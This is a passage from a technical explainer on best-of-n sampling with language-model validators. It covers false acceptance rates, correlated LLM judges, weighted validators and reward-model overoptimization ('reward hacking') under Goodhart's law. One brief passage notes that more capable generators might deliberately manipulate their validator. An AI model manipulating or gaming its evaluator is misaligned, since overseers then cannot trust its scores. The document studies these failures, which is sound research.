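A validator's false acceptance rate depends on the generator as well as the validator. Iyengar measured the rate for HumanEval's original tests with 17 generators and found that it rose almost perfectly in step with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. MBPP showed the same pattern with ten generators. This is probably because a weak model's wrong programs fail in obvious ways, while a strong model's often fail only on unusual inputs that a short test suite leaves out.

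Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' 2024 result, although they reported that *weaker* models produce more false positives. The two papers use the term differently. Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass. The 2024 paper's rate is the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many wrong programs the model writes. Suppose GPT-4o solved 90% of the exercises and Vicuna-7B 10%, and every correct program passed. With the false acceptance rates above, about 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's, because GPT-4o would write far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of them would pass.

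Validators that give scores behave differently from tests. Iyengar applied a fixed threshold to the scores of 19 reward models on MATH500. For 16 of them, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar instead set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only nine of the 19, about what chance would produce.

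The validator had given the larger model's answers higher scores, whether they were right or wrong. A developer can fix this calibration problem by re-tuning the threshold whenever the generator changes. A uniform shift in scores does not affect best-of-n. A pass/fail test suite has no threshold to adjust, so the only fix is to write better tests.

### Judges that share mistakes

One remedy for an unreliable validator is to have several validators vote. This works very well if they make independent mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far this independence holds for nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer.

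The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge got 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation between judges into an effective number of independent votes:

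$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The measured correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. As more judges join, this number approaches $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6, so even a hundred judges with the same average correlation would be worth fewer than three independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

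Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the effective number of votes was also about two on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even when they used the correct answers. The comparison with the best judge slightly disadvantages the panel, since a user without an answer key would not know which judge was best.

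### When more votes make acceptance worse

Instead of adding votes to get a final verdict on each item, a best-of-n system can use them to decide which candidates to accept. Iyengar worked out when this helps. Let $T_k$ be the share of correct candidates that a majority of $k$ judge calls accepts, and $F_k$ the share of wrong ones. The precision ceiling falls, compared with a single call, exactly when

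$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

Voting lowers the ceiling if it raises acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of right ones. This can happen because a majority vote makes the more likely verdict of a single call even more likely. If each call has a 75% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a large enough vote will almost always accept it.

One of Iyengar's examples uses a generator that is right 40% of the time. Of its wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of being accepted on each call to a judge, and the rest have a 5% chance. A single call therefore accepts 47% of the wrong answers, while a very large vote accepts 60%. If the judges always accept 90% of the correct answers and always reject the rest, voting doesn't change how many correct answers are accepted, and the ceiling on success falls from 56% to 50%. If instead every correct answer has a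 60% chance of being accepted on each call, a large vote accepts them all, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the same increase in false acceptances.

Real judges produced both outcomes. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language models on answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each call went to one of the eight at random:

| | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong answers accepted, nine calls instead of one | +5% | −25% |
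| Change in correct answers accepted | +3% | +7% |
| Average precision ceiling, one call | 71.8% | 56.9% |
| Average precision ceiling, nine calls | 71.7% | 63.8% |
| Questions where nine calls lowered the ceiling | 61% | 14% or fewer |

The changes in the first two rows are relative, so on MATH500 the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the 11,015 wrong MATH500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. These answers fall in a blind spot, a kind of mistake that validators repeatedly approve, so asking again mostly repeats the error. Calling the validator nine times changed the success rate on MATH500 by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

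On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' disagreements were more useful. Nine calls raised success by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. A calculation from the judges' average error rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points for 64 candidates, which was too high because it ignored how the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question. When Iyengar used separate rates for each question, the predicted gain was 4.6 points.

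Extra judge calls also use compute that could go toward generating more candidates. Assuming a judge call uses as much compute as generating a candidate, always making nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best split of the budget on GPQA, and always making one call scored 2.6 points below it. On MATH500, one call was almost optimal.

### Weighting weak validators

A simple vote gives a poor validator as much influence as a good one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a method that weights each validator by its estimated accuracy.

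The weights follow from the same odds as the precision ceiling. A validator's acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by $t/f$, and its rejection multiplies them by $(1-t)/(1-f)$. Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time. A good validator with $t = 90\%$ and $f = 20\%$ accepts one of its candidates, and a poor validator with $t = 60\%$ and $f = 50\%$ rejects it. The good validator multiplies the odds by 4.5 and the poor one by 0.8, so the candidate is 61% likely to be correct. If the verdicts were reversed, it would be 6% likely to be correct. An unweighted vote would be tied in both cases.

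The difficulty is finding $t$ and $f$ without an answer key. Weaver infers them from how often the validators agree. Let $S_i$ be 1 if validator $i$ accepts a candidate and 0 if it does not. If two validators make independent mistakes, the covariance of their verdicts, which measures how far they vary together, is

$$\text{Cov}(S_i, S_j) = p(1-p)(t_i-f_i)(t_j-f_j)$$

A validator that guesses has $t = f$, so its verdicts don't vary with anyone else's. Accurate validators agree with one another because they are all responding to the same thing, the correctness of the candidate. Three validators give three equations of this kind, enough to solve for their three values of $t - f$, provided that most validators are better than chance. Each validator's overall acceptance rate then separates $t$ from $f$. In practice, Weaver has four steps:

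1. It rescales every validator's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. It turns the scores into accept or reject verdicts, using a small set of labeled questions to choose the thresholds and estimate $p$.
3. It drops validators that seem uninformative, such as those that accept nearly everything.
4. It finds the values of $t$ and $f$ that best fit the agreement between all pairs, then returns the candidate most likely to be correct.

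Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 reward models and judges to choose among 100 candidate outputs from Llama 3.3 70B. The averages cover four benchmarks, including the two shown here. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA.

| How the system chose | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 72.7% |
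| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closed 82% of the gap between a single attempt and coverage, compared with 3% for a plain average of ten reward models. Running 33 validators takes a lot of compute, but a 400-million-parameter model trained on Weaver's combined scores kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy.

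The method still needs some labels. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every reward model, the average was 79.0%. Labels for 1% of the questions raised it to 84.5%, and labels for 5% raised it to 87.5%. The paper also fits separate weights for easier and harder questions, but it sorts the questions by the share of candidates that are correct, which a user without an answer key would not know.

The assumption that validators make mistakes independently is also doubtful, because Kohli's judges were strongly correlated. Validators that share a blind spot agree more often, so the equation overestimates their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues themselves attribute the shrinking benefit of extra validators to shared biases on hard questions.

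Iyengar found that Weaver's results varied greatly between tasks. On MATH500, picking the candidate with the highest Weaver score succeeded 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, it succeeded only about 43% of the time, less than a single judge call. This test used a different Llama model and more of the GPQA questions than the test that produced the 72.1% figure, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Iyengar's results still suggest that a developer should try Weaver on the actual task before relying on it.

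### One vote from a different kind of check

If the judges on a panel share mistakes, a check based on different evidence might help more than another judge. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) tested this on 3,241 programs for HumanEval+ and MBPP+ exercises. Seven language models judged whether each program was correct. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running 20% of the tests.

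Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3% after the replacement, even though the panel's worth under the effective-votes formula barely changed, from 2.61 independent votes to 2.57, a difference within the noise.

Replacing one vote out of seven can change the outcome only if the votes split 4–3. That happened for 16.2% of the programs, and accuracy on those rose by 11.2 points. In one of these cases, a program used a short formula to count the $n$-digit numbers that start or end with 1. The formula was right, but four judges rejected it, one of them after working out a mistaken formula of its own. The program passed the tests, and replacing one vote reversed the decision.

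A system therefore needs to run the extra check only when the panel is split by one vote. If the check always replaces a judge on the majority side, it decides all of these cases, and accuracy rises to 85.6%. But most of the panel's errors (370 of 569) had a margin of at least three votes, so changing one vote could not correct them.

The original panel was only slightly more accurate than accepting every program, which would have been right 80.4% of the time. The best single judge (87.2%) and the partial tests alone (87.6%) were both more accurate than any version of the panel. The tests had a built-in advantage because Shu defined a correct program as one that passes the full suite, so a subset of that suite can miss bugs but can never reject a correct program. Running the tests also took 49 milliseconds, compared with 5.7 seconds for one judge call, so there was no reason to reserve them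 for close votes. Reserving a check for close votes makes more sense when the check is expensive, such as a review by a human expert, and there is some other reason to keep the panel.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The best validator, threshold and number of votes vary by task, so Iyengar proposes a method called SPLIT for choosing them. It takes a sample of questions with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 candidates each, and estimates the solve rates and the validator's error rates. It then calculates the expected success of every available plan and picks the best one within the budget.

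On new questions, SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight in every setting, while each fixed rule that Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Some of these comparisons overstate SPLIT's advantage. The rule "always use the strongest model" lost 12 points on MATH mainly because some budgets were too small for even one sample from that model, and a sensible developer would not follow the rule in that case. With real tests on CodeContests, SPLIT's advantage over the same rule was not statistically significant.

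The measurements also help decide whether a second generator is worth adding. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, for example, tend to fail on the same MATH problems. Mixing their candidates raised success by 1.6 points, compared with the roughly five points expected if their failures were independent.

SPLIT can also save compute by stopping work on a question as soon as the validator accepts a candidate, because under the accept/reject rule further samples can't improve the expected result. Using the saved compute on unsolved questions raised success on CodeContests by about half a point.

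All of this depends on testing the generator that the system will use. When Iyengar forecast the coverage of a pool of 175 coding systems from only the oldest ones, small samples gave predictions that were much too low, because the later systems were far stronger. A newer generator can raise a test suite's false acceptance rate, so a developer who upgrades the generator also has to measure the validator again.

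## Why larger pools favor the validator's mistakes

Suppose one output in every 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than anything else the generator writes. A pool of 10 candidates contains such an output 1% of the time, a pool of 100 contains one 9.5% of the time, and a pool of 1,000 contains one 63% of the time. Best-of-n returns it whenever it is there. Suppose also that the generator is right half the time and that the validator makes no other mistakes:

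| Candidates | Chance that the pool contains the bad output | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

The success rate is $0.999^n - 0.499^n$, the chance that the pool avoids the bad output minus the chance that it contains only ordinary wrong answers. Success rises at first because the second term shrinks quickly. After about ten candidates, almost every pool contains a correct answer, and more sampling mainly raises the chance of drawing the bad output.

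Larger pools favor the validator's mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. The generator samples as usual, without access to the validator's scores. A developer who tested the validator on a few hundred random outputs would probably find no mistakes.

Researchers call it overoptimization or reward hacking when the chosen candidate's score keeps rising as the pool grows but its true quality falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) borrows a classification that divides the law into several forms. In the regressional form, the score is quality plus noise, and selection partly rewards the noise. In the extremal form, selection reaches outputs so unusual that the score no longer tracks quality. The regressional form makes the chosen output worse than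 its score suggests, but on its own it usually doesn't make choices from larger pools worse.

### Regression to the mean

When companies bid for an oil lease of uncertain value, the winner tends to be the company that overestimated it the most. Economists call this the winner's curse. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the same reasoning to best-of-n. If all the candidates are equally good, their scores differ only by error, so the winner is the candidate with the largest error in its favor. If they differ in quality, the winner usually has both higher quality and a more favorable error than average.

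Let a candidate's score be $s = q + e$, where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is an independent error. If both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the expected quality of a candidate with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \bar q + (s - \bar s)\,\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q)+\text{Var}(e)}$$

where $\bar q$ and $\bar s$ are the averages over all the generator's outputs. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. It shrinks every score toward the average. If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, so a candidate that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better on average.

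The table shows how this affects best-of-n when quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1. All values are distances above the average output.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality with a perfect validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The winner's score overstates its quality by 1.1 points with ten candidates and by 2.7 with 10,000, so a developer who judged the system by its scores would badly overestimate the answers. But the winner's true quality also rises in every row. A noisier validator slows the rise without reversing it. If the error had four times the variance of quality, the winner among 100 candidates would still be 1.1 points better than average.

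Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the formula, which also holds approximately when the error is small and bounded but not normal. If this were the only problem, better scores would always mean better outputs. But true quality fell in their experiments, so there must have been another problem.

### When wrong answers have more variable scores

The formula assumes that the error is equally large for every candidate. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) drop that assumption for questions with right and wrong answers. They treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct candidate and the best-scoring wrong one. They model the scores in each group as normally distributed, but allow the two groups to have different averages and spreads.

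Suppose that half of the candidates are correct. The correct ones score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong ones score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A correct candidate then outscores a wrong one 71% of the time, so the validator is clearly useful. Working out the success rates gives:

| Candidates | Success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 65% |
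| 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 21% |

With 100 candidates, the user would be better off without the validator, because the scores of wrong answers extend further than those of correct answers at the top as well as at the bottom. About 69% of candidates that score near 2 are correct, compared with only 12% of those that score near 5. Small pools rarely contain a candidate that scores 5, but most pools of 10,000 do. As the pool grows, success depends more and more on what share of the very highest-scoring candidates are correct, as Iyengar's limit describes.

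A validator could plausibly end up with such scores because correct solutions to a math problem tend to resemble one another, while wrong ones range from obvious nonsense to polished arguments with one hidden flaw.

Yano and colleagues give a rough formula for the pool size at which the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one:

$$n^\star = e^{d^2/2}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

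Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ are the average scores of correct and wrong candidates, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ are the standard deviations. In the example, the formula gives about 7, close to the actual peak in success at five candidates. The formula is only a rough estimate of the peak, and it ignores the share of candidates that are correct. It is mainly useful for showing how sensitive the result is to the standard deviations. If the wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1.5, the formula would give about 270,000, far more candidates than almost anyone would draw.

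When the scores of correct answers have the wider spread, the success rate approaches 100% as the pool grows, but more slowly than with a perfect validator. A perfect validator's failure rate shrinks exponentially with the pool size n. If the learned validator's scores are normally distributed, its failure rate shrinks roughly as a power of n, so each further reduction takes a much larger pool.

### Rare but very large errors

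The quality of the chosen output can also decline as the pool grows when the validator's error is unrelated to quality, provided that the error is heavy-tailed. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that value increases. Insurance losses and stock market returns are standard examples, while normal distributions have light tails.

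When the validator's error is normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from a good output with a fairly large upward error, whereas with heavy-tailed error it most likely comes from an ordinary output with an enormous one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for outputs that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average quality of these outputs returns to that of an unselected output if the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and quality has a much lighter one. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. Both results assume that error and quality are independent.

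They then simulated best-of-n with pools of up to 65,536 candidates, running 100 trials per setting. Quality had a standard deviation of 2 and most of the errors a standard deviation of 1, so quality accounted for 80% of the variation in scores. By ordinary standards this is a good validator. Quality followed either a normal distribution or a somewhat heavier-tailed one, and the error followed one of five distributions:

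| Error distribution | What happened to true quality as the pool grew |
|---|---|
| Normal | It rose throughout. |
| Lognormal, or one of two Student's t distributions | It rose, then fell. In five of six combinations the fall began at around 100 to 1,000 candidates; in the sixth it came much later. |
| Lévy, with a tail so heavy that its variance is infinite | It never rose noticeably above average. |

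Independent error can't, on average, make best-of-n worse than returning a random candidate. A better output is always at least as likely to reach any given score, so selection can stop helping but cannot favor bad outputs. If larger pools give worse results than a single attempt, the validator must be making larger errors in favor of worse outputs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about best-of-n. They consider scores whose tails satisfy

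$$P(|s| \ge t) \le 2\exp\big(-(t/K)^\theta\big)$$

for some constant $K$. Smaller values of $\theta$ allow heavier tails: a normal distribution has $\theta = 2$, and anything below 1 is heavy-tailed. They prove that selection raises the average score by at most an amount of order $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates doubles $\log n$, so it raises this limit by a factor of 1.4 for a normal distribution and 4 for $\theta = 0.5$. They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe versions of the problem. In training with a limit on KL divergence, by contrast, a heavy-tailed score can rise without bound even if the model barely changes.

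The two papers' findings on the safety of best-of-n are compatible. The simulated declines came from lognormal and Student's t errors, whose tails are too heavy for the 2026 bound to apply. The bound also covers only the validator's score and does not limit the loss of true quality. Suppose the error has a tail with $\theta = 0.5$ and quality is normal. The score then grows no faster than the bound allows, but the theorem of Kwa and colleagues still applies, so quality eventually falls back to average and the slowly rising score can consist almost entirely of error.

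It's less clear that real validators have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs from Llama 2 7B-chat with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also used an optimization method to search for text that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found beat an average output by only 1.9 points, and the generator would write it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$, so no pool of realistic size would contain it. Best-of-n can only exploit flaws in the validator that the generator's outputs happen to trigger, which protects it from many flaws that a deliberate attacker could find.

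These scores come from two small, old models, and light-tailed scores are evidence, but not proof, of light-tailed errors. Still, if validators like these have light-tailed errors and overoptimization occurs anyway, heavy tails can't be the whole explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the error depends on quality.

One of the paper's examples has no heavy tails. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The validator scores very good and very bad outputs exactly, but it adds normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to mediocre outputs, those within one standard deviation of the average. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the validator has no overall bias. About one draw in a thousand is a mediocre output that scores above 6, while only about one in a billion is an excellent output that does. The highest scorers in a huge pool are therefore almost all mediocre.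 The paper gives their average quality in the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the best of the mediocre outputs need the smallest error to reach a high score. The quality of the chosen output therefore levels off as the pool grows, whereas it would keep rising if the error were normal and independent of quality. Quality would decline only if high scores went to worse outputs.

### Scores that fail outside the training data

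A validator learns from a finite set of outputs, and selecting for high scores can favor outputs unlike any in that set. Gao and colleagues give the example of a validator that learns to prefer longer answers because they were always better in its training data. This rule works until answers become longer than those in the training data and the extra text stops helping. They also report that, in other experiments, models trained against a reward model produced very long answers even where a short one would have been better.

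Suppose that a generator's answers average 400 words with a standard deviation of 150, and that extra length helps up to 800 words and hurts after that. If a validator always scores longer answers higher, it picks an answer of about 630 words from a pool of ten, 780 from a pool of 100 and 890 from a pool of 1,000. Favoring length is right for nearly all of the generator's answers, because they are under 800 words, but in the largest pool it leads the validator to select an answer that is too long.

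This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and Gao and colleagues think it was the main cause of the declines they measured. Their explanation fits the measurements, but they didn't isolate the cause directly.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also discusses two other forms of Goodhart's law. In the causal form, for example, length and quality go together only because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then makes answers longer but no more informative, so the effect resembles noise. In the adversarial form, the generator manipulates the validator. According to the paper, the GPT-3 models in its experiments weren't capable enough for this to be expected, but more capable systems might do it, and the measured patterns might then no longer hold. The calculations above don't assume that the generator tries to deceive the validator.

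### Why average accuracy is not enough

A natural response is to make the validator more accurate. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much that helps. They measure the validator's accuracy by its mean squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(v(x,y)-q(x,y))^2\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator, $v$ is the validator's score and $q$ is true quality, on the same scale from 0 to $R$. They then compare best-of-n with an imaginary, better generator $\pi^*$, and describe how far the real generator is from it with the number

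$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If the better generator produced only the best 10% of the real generator's outputs, each of those outputs would be ten times as probable as it is under the real generator, and $C$ would be 10. The paper calls $C$ "coverage," but other papers use that term for pass@n, which is a different quantity.

Once the pool is large enough relative to $C$, the expected shortfall in true quality compared with the better generator is at most, up to a constant factor,

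$$R\,\frac{C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an output as good as the better generator's. The second grows because selection can magnify the validator's errors. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as in a single draw. In the worst case, the outputs that become up to n times as likely are the ones the validator overrates. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average error on the selected output to $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$.

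For a sense of how the terms trade off, take $C = 10$, $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and leave out the logarithm and the constants:

| Candidates | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This validator is off by only about 0.01 on a typical output. But with 10,000 candidates, the guarantee is worthless because the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway.

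An upper bound can be too pessimistic, so Huang and colleagues also prove that there are cases in which the loss really does grow at this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof relies on errors in outputs that the generator rarely writes. A simplified version goes as follows. Choose a pool size n, and suppose the validator is exact except for one kind of output that the generator writes once in n draws. It overrates that output by $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, which is just enough to put it first. The mean squared error is then

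$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot n\varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon^2$$

so the validator meets its accuracy target. But a pool of n candidates contains the overrated output about 63% of the time, and best-of-n returns it whenever it does. The average loss is about $0.63\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the validator would overrate one output in a thousand by 0.32. A test on 500 random outputs would miss this flaw 61% of the time. A test on $m$ typical outputs will often miss mistakes that affect fewer than one output in $m$, while a large pool is more likely to contain them. Testing on the highest-scoring outputs from large pools would reveal more of these mistakes.

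Better average accuracy reduces the shortfall only slowly. Even with the ideal pool size, the guaranteed shortfall is roughly proportional to the cube root of the mean squared error, so cutting that error by a factor of 1,000 reduces it only by a factor of 10. The best possible method would reduce it by a factor of about 32, which is why Huang and colleagues propose a more pessimistic way of sampling. Best-of-n does better if the comparison generator doesn't make any single output much more probable. The first term then shrinks exponentially and a smaller pool is enough, but the second term remains.

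All of this concerns the worst case. The validator with independent normal error also has a mean squared error, but its choices never get worse as the pool grows. The bound therefore shows that a low average error can't rule out a decline, but it doesn't predict whether or where a real system's quality will peak. The safe pool size can also differ between prompts, and a user has no easy way to find it.

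### One turning point, or more

According to a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), average true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. Quality that rises and then falls would therefore not recover in a still larger pool.

They begin by replacing each score with its percentile $u$ among all the outputs the generator could write, on a scale from 0 to 1. This doesn't affect which candidate wins. If $q(u)$ is the average true quality of outputs at percentile $u$, then the expected quality of the winner is

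$$f(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

The factor $nu^{n-1}$ describes where the winner is likely to rank. With one candidate, every percentile is equally likely. With ten, the winner is at the 91st percentile on average, and with 100, at the 99th. Increasing $n$ therefore shifts weight toward the top of the validator's scale, so $f(n)$ depends more and more on the quality of the outputs ranked there.

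A curve with at most one turn can have four shapes. Yano and colleagues arrive at the same four for questions with right and wrong answers, and their normal distributions show what can produce each one:

| Name in Khalaf and colleagues | Small pools | Large pools | Normal scores that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Quality rises | Quality rises | Correct answers have the higher average and the wider spread |
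| Reward hacking | Quality rises | Quality falls | Correct answers have the higher average, wrong ones the wider spread |
| Reward grokking | Quality falls | Quality rises | Wrong answers have the higher average, correct ones the wider spread |
| Immediate decline | Quality falls | Quality falls | Wrong answers have the higher average and the wider spread |

Choosing between two candidates is better than taking one if and only if the validator scores a correct answer above a wrong one more than half the time. Validator benchmarks usually report this frequency as ranking accuracy, but it isn't enough to predict how well selection works with large pools.

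The theorem assumes that candidates are independent draws from a fixed generator, that no two outputs have the same score, and that true quality is bounded. The assumption about ties fails for a validator that grades on a five-point scale. The other assumptions are fairly mild, and Khalaf and colleagues describe the result as covering any bounded measure of quality.

That claim is too strong. Suppose an output has quality 1 if it ranks between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and quality 0 otherwise. The formula then gives an average quality of 0.09 with one candidate, 0.70 with 30, 0.06 with 500 and 0.63 with 10,000. Quality rises, falls and rises again, changing direction twice. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n, the number of candidates.

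The conclusion does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. The opening example meets that condition because its outputs are wrong in the lower half of the scale, correct in most of the upper half, and wrong again in the top 0.1%. Many plausible validators also meet it, such as one that is reliable up to a point and then increasingly misled by length, but a validator with several blind spots, some rarer than others, may not.

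If the curve can turn only once, a developer choosing n can stop searching when measured quality falls, because larger pools will only lower it further. Khalaf and colleagues rely on this for their tuning method, HedgeTune. If the curve can turn several times, the search might settle on a peak that isn't the highest.

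## How much quality is lost in experiments

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues let a 6-billion-parameter validator choose from larger and larger pools of GSM8K solutions. Accuracy rose until the pools held 400 candidates per problem, then began to fall, though a pool of 100 already captured most of the benefit. They suggested that the risk of finding wrong solutions that the validator scored highly eventually outweighed the benefit of searching further. The validator had trained on only 100 solutions per problem, so the largest pools were also more likely to contain kinds of mistakes absent from its training data. They did not investigate the decline further.

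GSM8K has an answer key, so a program could detect the drop. On open-ended tasks, people have to judge the chosen outputs, and measuring such small changes takes many judgments.

### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a model as the judge. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from an earlier OpenAI project, InstructGPT, and treated its score as true quality. They called it the gold model. The experiment had four steps:

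1. A 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 generator wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the one with the higher score counted as better. This produced 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers set aside 10,000 of them for testing.
3. Validators with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the other 90,000.
4. Each validator chose from pools of different sizes, and the gold model scored the answers it chose.

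The gold scores are distances from the generator's average output, in standard deviations.

The researchers did not need a new pool for every pool size. Sort one large pool of $N$ candidates by the validator's score, and let $q_{(j)}$ be the gold score of the candidate in position $j$ from the bottom. The average result of best-of-n over all possible groups of $n$ candidates is then

$$\sum_{j=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,q_{(j)}$$

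The fraction is the chance that candidate $j$ wins in a random group. In a pool of four with $n = 2$, the top candidate wins half of the groups, the second wins a third, and the third wins a sixth. This method gives much less noisy results than drawing separate pools, and anyone with a labeled pool can use it.

### Measuring how far selection goes

Pool size only describes best-of-n, so Gao and colleagues plotted their results against KL divergence, which also works for a retrained generator. Here it measures how far the distribution of returned outputs has moved from the generator's own. Best-of-n makes an output at percentile $u$ of the validator's scores $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as in a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the returned outputs gives

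$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) with 16 candidates, 5.9 with 1,000 and 10 with 60,000. Except in very small pools, drawing ten times as many candidates adds about 2.3 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence, because several draws can produce the same output. Suppose a generator has two possible outputs, each with a probability of one half, and the validator prefers one of them. Selection can at most return the preferred output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large the pool. With 1,000 candidates, the formula would give 5.9 nats.

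The formula is accurate when a pool is unlikely to contain repeats. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With 1,000 candidates and a $\delta$ of one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats, and any particular long answer is likely to have a probability below that $\delta$. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula too high even with about 20 candidates.

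The correction doesn't affect which pool size works best, because the formula only converts $n$ to a KL divergence. It matters when researchers compare best-of-n with another method at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n has diverged less from the original model than the formula implies, so published comparisons tend to understate how well it does.

### The curve

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score of the chosen answers closely followed

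$$R(d) = d\,(a - bd)$$

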